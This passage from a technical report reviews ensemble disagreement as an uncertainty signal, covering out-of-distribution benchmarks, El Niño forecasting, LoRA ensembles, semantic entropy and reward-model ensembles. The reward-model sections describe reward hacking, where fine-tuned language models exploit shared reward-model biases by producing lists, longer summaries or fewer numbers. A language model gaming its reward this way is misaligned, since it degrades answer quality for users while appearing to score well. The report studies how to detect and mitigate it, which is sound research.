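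An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that disagreement is 0.02 when the members' predictions are confident and 0.10 when they are uncertain, whether or not the image is shifted. If the predictions are uncertain for 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones, the average disagreement is 0.028 on familiar images and 0.052 on shifted ones. The average nearly doubles, but if we already know how uncertain the predictions for an image are, the disagreement doesn't help us tell whether the image is shifted.

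This failure is specific to the way plain ensembles approximate an exact Bayesian calculation, and isn't a property of epistemic uncertainty in general. When Abe and colleagues ran the exact calculation, the variance between plausible models rose on unfamiliar data, even at equal noise.

### The larger single network

For the Brier score, an ensemble's gain over its average member equals the disagreement term above. Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network improves predictions for the same images that an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 (familiar images) and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1 (shifted images). For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10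 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect from two ensembles that perform equally well.

They also compared accuracy on familiar and shifted images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Accuracy on familiar images largely predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed almost the same line as single networks. The ensembles' NLL and Brier scores on shifted data were also close to what their scores on familiar data would predict. The same held for ensembles that mixed architectures, and for Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

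These results are why the test procedure includes a network of equal accuracy. Ensembles can still be useful because, as Abe and colleagues point out, training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. All the shifted images belonged to known classes, so the study doesn't show whether the wider network would detect new classes as well as the ensemble.

### What this leaves open for ensembles trained to disagree

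Both studies used plain ensembles, whose members were not trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. A successful diversity term would change Abe and colleagues' result by making members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones of equal difficulty. It may also change which score works best. For the ensembles with regularised disagreement described earlier, which train on unlabelled data, the distance between members' predictions worked far better than total entropy.

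A designer can check whether a diversity term adds information by sorting the test inputs into groups by average member entropy and calculating the AUROC of the disagreement score for detecting unfamiliar inputs within each group. If the AUROC is close to 50% in every group, disagreement adds nothing to the members' own uncertainty. The term does add information if the AUROC is clearly higher and stays higher on kinds of unfamiliar input that weren't used in training or tuning.

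A comparison with a larger network is also still necessary. The baselines should include a single network that matches the plain ensemble, because diversity terms often make large classifiers less accurate, and a network matched only to the diversity-trained ensemble would be too weak a baseline.

### Current standings

The most recent large table for the OpenOOD benchmarks comes from *RankOOD* (2026), which compares its method with 35 others, largely using results published by OpenOOD. The method trains a classifier to rank all the classes in a typical order for each kind of image, and flags images that produce an unusual order. The table below shows AUROC on the near sets, then the far sets. *RankOOD* calls the third dataset TinyImageNet, but its numbers are those of OpenOOD's ImageNet-200.

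| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0%, 90.7% | 80.3%, 77.8% | 83.3%, 90.1% |
| Energy | 87.6%, 91.2% | 80.9%, 79.8% | 82.5%, 90.9% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 90.6%, 93.0% | 80.2%, 82.4% | 81.6%, 93.2% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3%, 96.7% | 78.5%, 81.5% | 82.7%, 93.0% |
| RankOOD | 90.2%, 93.2% | 80.7%, 83.6% | 85.3%, 92.1% |
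| Outlier exposure | 94.8%, 96.0% | 88.3%, 81.4% | 84.8%, 89.0% |
| MCD | 91.0%, 91.0% | 77.1%, 74.7% | 83.6%, 88.9% |

LogitNorm rescales the raw scores during training so that a network can't become more confident just by making them larger. Yu and Aizawa (2019) proposed maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), which trains two classifier heads on a shared network to disagree on outliers.

No method is best on every test. Among those that train without outliers, RankOOD has the highest average AUROC on the near sets, 85.4%. The simplest baseline, which uses the highest class probability as its score, reaches 83.9%, so years of work have improved this measure by only about 1.5 points. The improvement is clearer in FPR@95, which falls from 52.6% to 44.8% under the second definition.

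Rankings also change with the size of the task. ASH, which removes most of the values in a late layer before computing energy, reached 95.7% on the far sets for the full ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for the highest class probability. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, ASH reached only 75.3%, while the highest class probability reached 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues raised ASH's result on the near ImageNet sets from 78.2% to 82.2% by training on randomly mixed and altered copies of the images.

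Outlier exposure does best on the near sets for both CIFAR datasets. Its training outliers may have helped, because they come from ImageNet and one of the near sets also consists of small ImageNet pictures, though the outlier classes are absent from the test. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure does better on the near sets than on the far sets, which are supposed to be easier.

These tables don't show whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation, because they contain no plain ensembles. The first version, *OpenOOD* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), included plain ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout among its 35 methods, but neither appears in the main results of version 1.5. A designer can still apply many of the listed scores to an ensemble by averaging them over its members. Xia and Bouganis expected this to improve any score that beats a single network's entropy, but tested it only for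 energy.

### Recent tests with trained disagreement

MCD is the method in the OpenOOD table most similar to a diversity-trained ensemble, and its results are discouraging. Outlier exposure, which also uses outliers but trains one network to give flat predictions on them, had a higher AUROC than MCD in all six comparisons, though by only 0.1 points on the far sets for ImageNet-200. MCD's AUROC was clearly better than that of the baseline, the highest class probability, only on the near sets for CIFAR-10. Its average FPR@95 was also better than the baseline's, at 46.9% against 52.6% on near sets and 38.8% against 42.0% on far sets. But MCD has only two heads on one shared network, so these results don't rule out better performance from an ensemble of separate networks.

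*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) reports more favourable results on aerial and satellite images. It uses spiking networks, whose units communicate through pulses, and draws several ensemble members from a single network. Training with an objective that rewards disagreement lowered FPR@95 based on total entropy from 20.2% to 12.6% on one unfamiliar set and from 17.5% to 11.2% on another. The improvement was smaller in a second architecture. With mutual information as the score, the trained pseudo-ensemble had the best AUPR on three of four unfamiliar sets and came close to five separate networks on the fourth. These results support the idea that training can make disagreement more useful, but they come from the method's developers, and the members of a pseudo-ensemble start with little diversity.

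Mutual information also did well in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), which used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. It separated unfamiliar images more reliably than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, one of which was zero whenever the members' most probable classes agreed, even if their probabilities differed. This doesn't conflict with Xia and Bouganis's results, because the paper compares measures of disagreement with each other, not with total entropy or energy. The paper also warns that the ranking may depend on the type of shift and the test set-up.

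Results from images don't necessarily carry over to other data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested detection methods on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. A plain ensemble did slightly better than the highest class probability and energy, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two distance-aware single networks, DUQ and DDU, came last, although Gillis and Trappenberg place them in the top tier for detection. The paper describes the highest class probability as the best method overall, but Monte Carlo dropout has better estimates in its table.

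Researchers have only begun to make wider comparisons. According to *probly* (2026), each earlier benchmark of uncertainty methods uses a single way of representing uncertainty, such as a set of distributions or a distribution over probabilities. In reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes the variance between several predictors as one of its detectors, but treats it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete measure of how abnormal an input is.

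### Disagreement in a warming climate

The strongest case for treating disagreement among ensemble members as a warning of unfamiliar inputs comes from a very noisy task. McAfee and Barnes used climate model simulations to test El Niño forecasts under a warming scenario. Each network received three months of maps showing sea temperature, ocean heat and wind, and gave probabilities for four states, from La Niña to El Niño, in each of the next 24 months. McAfee and Barnes trained three plain ensembles of 100 members on data that started in 1850 and ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098, and tested all three on separate simulation runs.

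From about 2040, the members' forecasts got worse and the members disagreed more. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles that had not trained on the future climate. McAfee and Barnes had subtracted the average warming from the inputs, so the ensembles were reacting to changes in how strongly the ocean and winds vary.

For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, average member entropy fell slightly in the warmer climate, even though the forecasts were getting worse. A detector based on it would have rated the unfamiliar climate as more familiar than the old one. Xia and Bouganis found the opposite pattern with photographs, where average member entropy was a good score and disagreement was a poor one.

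The amount of noise in the familiar data probably explains the difference. A good image classifier is nearly certain about most familiar photographs, so its entropy can rise a lot on unfamiliar ones. A forecast two years ahead is uncertain even in a familiar climate. At that range the ensembles were only about 35% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing, so the members' entropy was already close to its maximum. Disagreement deserves more attention when familiar inputs already produce spread-out predictions.

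The rise in disagreement didn't indicate how much worse the forecasts had become. Disagreement rose most for short-range forecasts, while the relative increase in NLL was larger at five to ten months. It rose by similar amounts whatever the starting state, although forecasts that started from La Niña deteriorated most. McAfee and Barnes explain that their measure of disagreement equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member, not the error itself. The measure also can't detect a change in how the ocean responds if the inputs look the same as before.

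These results are averages over many months and 25 simulation runs, and the study doesn't report an AUROC for single forecasts. Disagreement can be much more reliable for a whole collection of inputs than for a single input. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used agreement between models to predict accuracy on entire shifted datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.93 for drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 0.98 for microscope images of cells.

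In the invented example with easy and hard images, a disagreement of 0.10 on one image could come from either the familiar or the shifted data. Averaged over 100 images, the disagreement would be about 0.028 (standard error 0.002) for familiar data and 0.052 (standard error 0.004) for shifted data. A monitoring system could therefore detect that the data have shifted, even if it can't tell which images are affected.

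## Ensembles of fine-tuned language models and reward models

The members of a plain ensemble start from separate random weights. Few teams can afford this for a large language model, because pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, accounts for most of the cost. Instead, they usually fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, which means training each copy briefly on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The copies share the features learned in pretraining and any errors those features cause.

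In the two-weight model at the beginning of this report, ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights have the same $d$. After fine-tuning on examples whose two inputs are equal, they therefore all give the same output at (2, 0), whether it is right or wrong.

Full copies also take up a lot of storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten fine-tuned copies of a model with two billion weights needed about 90 GB. An ensemble of ten heads (final layers) on one shared frozen model needed 9.34 GB. But these heads had only 20,480 trainable weights in total, and a head can't use information that the frozen features leave out.

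### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) lets members differ inside the network at a small cost. The pretrained weight matrix $W$ of a layer stays frozen, and member $m$ uses

$$W_m=W+B_mA_m,$$

where $A_m$ has only $r$ rows and $B_m$ only $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4%. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A_m$ and zeros in $B_m$. The product is then zero, so the adapted layers of every member initially behave exactly like those of the pretrained model.

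Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much sharing the start of training reduces disagreement between models. They trained pairs of small language models, with 2.7 to 170 million weights, on web text. In some pairs, the two models were trained separately from the beginning, while in others they shared the first part of training and then received the remaining text in different orders. They measured disagreement with the diversity for averaged scores defined earlier, which the table gives as a share of the disagreement between separately trained models.

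| Shared part of training | What trains afterwards | Disagreement retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All weights | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | All weights | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | All weights | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | All weights | 25–38% |
| 62.5% | Adapters only | 9–18% |

The average of two adapted models also had a higher loss than one model that had continued to train all its weights. The adapters used different optimiser settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way share far more than 62.5% of their training, so they should disagree even less. But fine-tuning also teaches a new task, often with a randomly initialised head, which can add some disagreement.

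A higher rank doesn't always increase disagreement. Raising it from 8 to half the layer's width increased the retained disagreement from 10% to 18% in the largest of these models but lowered it from 11% to 9% in the smallest. *POETS* (2026) uses adapters on the last layer of a language model to propose solutions to optimisation problems. It found that disagreement grew consistently as the rank rose from 16 to 256. Giving each member a different random weighting of the training data increased disagreement further.

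Disagreement between separately pretrained models carries useful information. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it was higher, in some cases several times higher, on chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text. Among the larger public models, it also ranked passages by avoidable error better than a single model's entropy did, with a bigger reference model used as a proxy for the truth. Disagreement fell by only 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. These results come from models with separate training histories, so they don't apply to adapters on one shared model.

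### Scoring answers with several reward models

Developers often fine-tune language models with a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It learns from pairs of answers for which a person has marked the better one. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. As training continues, the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it learned from. If it overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. The scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

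An ensemble of reward models can reduce this problem by lowering the scores of answers that its members disagree about. The table gives invented scores from five reward models for three answers to the same prompt. Suppose the clear answer is really the best.

| Answer | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
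| Off-topic | 5.0, 4.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.50 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wordy | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Two members greatly overrate the off-topic answer, and its average score is higher than the clear answer's. Its scores have a variance of 3.5, so subtracting half the variance lowers its result by 1.75 points and puts the clear answer ahead. Using the lowest score also puts the clear answer ahead of the off-topic one. But all five members overrate the wordy answer by about the same amount, so it wins under every rule.

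The coefficient depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the average doubles but the variance quadruples, so the coefficient has to be halved to keep the same ranking. The standard deviation avoids this because it doubles along with the average.

Another difficulty is that the training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but makes the ensemble appear to disagree about every response. The usual remedy is a small penalty on the square of $r_1+r_2$, which keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

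### Early results and shared errors

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a simulation, with a reward model of 7 billion weights in place of human judges. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million weights each, and later used it to evaluate the results. The five models started from the same pretrained model but had different randomly initialized heads and received the data in different orders. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

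One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The ensembles improved the judge's score of the chosen answer by about 30% with clean labels and 70–75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. With noisy labels, choosing by the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or subtracting half the variance from the average prevented it.

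Coste and colleagues also trained the language model by reinforcement learning. In this setting, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs. On a summarisation task, accuracy at the largest size averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining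 runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and each tended to score the other's top answers too highly.

The researchers then compared five-member ensembles from separate pretraining runs with ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used each to choose among generated summaries and counted how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model. The separately pretrained ensemble won 90% of these comparisons, the fine-tuned ensemble 87.3% and the average single model 85.3%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. The researchers found more reward hacking when they used a language model without that training as a second judge.

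Even separate pretraining left some errors that all the members shared:

- In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the training data were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
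- When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

Every member rewarded these changes, as with the wordy answer in the example, so subtracting the standard deviation gave much the same results as using the average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point formally, showing that disagreement contains information about the errors of individual judges but not about an error they all share.

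The training labels may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and random errors don't consistently favour any style of answer. Real preferences can contain a slight but consistent bias, for example towards longer answers. Every reward model in the ensemble learns this bias, and the language model then exploits it.

### A nuclear-norm term for adapters

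Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, observed that reward models built from adapters had too little diversity to give good uncertainty estimates. Their remedy was a diversity term on the adapters' weights. For each adapted layer, they stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_M$ on top of one another to form one tall matrix $A$ and reward

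$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}.$$

The nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and dividing by it removes the incentive to make the weights larger. With two adapters of rank 1, each $A_m$ is a single row. If both rows have length 1 and are identical, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows have length 1 but are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 1.41.

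The term compares only the matrices $A_m$, and the matrices $B_m$ can still turn different $A_m$ into similar predictions. The ratio is also almost at its maximum before training begins, because random rows in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. For five adapters of rank 8 in a layer with 4,096 inputs, it starts at about 99.9% of the maximum. The term can therefore add very little diversity at the start, but it can keep the rows from becoming similar during training.

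The rest of the objective may matter more. As printed, it is

$$\ln\sigma\big(\bar r(y^+)-\bar r(y^-)\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{the average ratio over layers},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, $\bar r$ is the members' average score, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. The paper calls this a loss, but training has to maximise it, so code that minimises a loss needs the opposite sign on both parts. The first part fits only the average score, which makes this joint training (β = 1), so learner collusion could inflate the spread that serves as the uncertainty estimate.

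The table compares a single fully fine-tuned reward model with five-member adapter ensembles.

| Base model | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million weights | Single model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| | Adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| | Adapters with nuclear-norm term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Single model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| | Adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
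| | Adapters with nuclear-norm term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term raised accuracy by one point for the larger model and did not raise it for the smaller one. The only evidence on unfamiliar answers is a plot of uncertainty during reinforcement learning. Uncertainty rose more gradually with the term than without it, when it rose quickly while the answers were still good and made them hard to distinguish from later, overoptimised answers. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as better detection of unfamiliar answers but do not report an AUROC.

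In the summarisation experiment, subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward prevented overoptimisation, but training on the same diverse ensemble's average score did not. The baseline in the main comparison, however, was ordinary training with a single reward model, so the improvement could come from the ensemble or the subtraction. The comparison also doesn't show how much the nuclear-norm term contributed.

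### Recent tests

Few studies have tested diversity terms on language models directly. The most informative experiment, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, used pairs of small models that shared 62.5% of their training. One model then continued as usual while the other trained with the β objective, which rewarded it for differing from the first. The table gives results in bits per byte on held-out web text for models with 2.8 million weights. Lower losses are better.

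| Pair | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start, β = 0 | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Shared start, β = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Shared start, β = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At β = 1, diversity nearly tripled, but the members' loss also rose, which offset 93% to 106% of the added diversity across four model sizes. When the pair averaged probabilities instead of scores, the ensemble got worse at every size. The best result in the table for a shared start, at β = 0.5, closed only about 4% of the ensemble's gap with separate training.

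Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the penalty pointless. That seems fair for prediction accuracy on familiar text, although they tested values below 1 at only one model size. They didn't test whether the extra disagreement helps detect unfamiliar text. All the models' weights were trainable, so adapters might respond differently.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) does test detection, with more favourable results. It trains 32 heads on DistilBERT, a small frozen language model, to sort newsgroup messages into five topics. A diversity term pushes the heads' weights towards right angles to each other. On far-OOD inputs, which were messages with their words shuffled, the term raised the detection result for the mutual information score from 0.825 to 0.881. Accuracy on familiar topics rose from 87.2% to 87.9%. Measures of disagreement detected unfamiliar text better than measures of confidence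 did, the reverse of what Xia and Bouganis found for photographs. Shuffled text is an artificial test, and detection was harder for messages on five related but unknown topics, where the ensemble with the diversity term reached 0.773.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested a similar idea and found that pushing the small sets of weights specific to each BatchEnsemble member towards orthogonality worked no better than initialising them with random signs. A result for one ensemble design is therefore weak evidence about another.

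Even when an adapter method detects unfamiliar text, disagreement may not be the most useful signal. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) used a Bayesian version of adapters to fine-tune language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then gave them text from two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Epistemic uncertainty, which disagreement measures, differed between familiar and unfamiliar text, but aleatoric uncertainty separated them most clearly.

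*RewardUQ* (2026) is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. It covers ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian final layer, on models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights (up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout). No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that keep the shared model frozen. Those methods did much better when the shared model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that adapter ensembles resist reward hacking better than ensembles of simple heads.

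The ensembles in RewardUQ use a penalty that keeps each member's weights near their own random starting values, as in the anchored ensemble described earlier. None has a term that compares members' predictions. The penalty suits separate heads, which start as different random functions. It is less suitable for adapters that start with $B_m$ at zero, because pulling their weights back to the start also pulls every member towards the same pretrained features. RewardUQ measures accuracy and calibration on a fixed benchmark and doesn't use the reward models to train a language model, so its results don't show whether a better starting model reduces reward hacking or gives every member the same weakness.

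A team that can't pretrain its own models may be able to make its ensemble more diverse by building the members on public models from different developers. These models may still share training text and preference data, so the team should look for answers that all the members overrate. One way is to have people periodically judge a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training, including those on which the members agree.

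### Disagreement between models and variation between answers

A language model usually chooses each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to estimate uncertainty without training a second model. The method targets confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that may change if the question is asked again.

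Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened. It answers "1932" four times, "It opened in 1932" three times and "1930" three times. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping by meaning puts 70% of the answers in one group and 30% in the other, which gives 0.61. In practice, another language model usually decides which answers mean the same. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that semantic entropy detected errors more reliably than confidence measures based on the probabilities of individual words.

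Semantic entropy corresponds to the entropy of one member in the decomposition given earlier, and disagreement between models corresponds to the mutual information score. These two measures can give opposite results. The table shows two models that choose between the answers "1932" and "1930".

| Models' answers | Semantic entropy of each model | Mutual information between models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gives both answers equally often | 0.69 | 0 |
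| One always says "1932", the other always "1930" | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both always give the same wrong year | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy misses an error that a model repeats every time. Disagreement between models can reveal such an error, but it misses uncertainty that is the same in every model. Neither measure detects an error that every model makes consistently, which is a particular risk when the models share their pretraining. High semantic entropy can also be a false alarm, because a request such as "name a river in France" has many correct answers.

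A small number of samples can also miss a less common answer. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, five samples will all agree in 59% of cases. More samples make this less likely but take more computation for every question. An adapter ensemble also needs extra training, and comparing its members' written answers still requires grouping them by meaning.

Sampling cannot replace an ensemble for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. An ordinary reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so scoring it again provides no information about the model's errors. Sampling more answers from the language model shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't show whether the reward model scores them correctly.

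Question-answering systems can use both measures. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes semantic entropy from five sampled answers, and uncertainty about knowledge from five rank-8 adapters trained with different seeds. Adapters on the same model tend to agree, so a low value of the second measure is weak evidence that the model has learned the answer.
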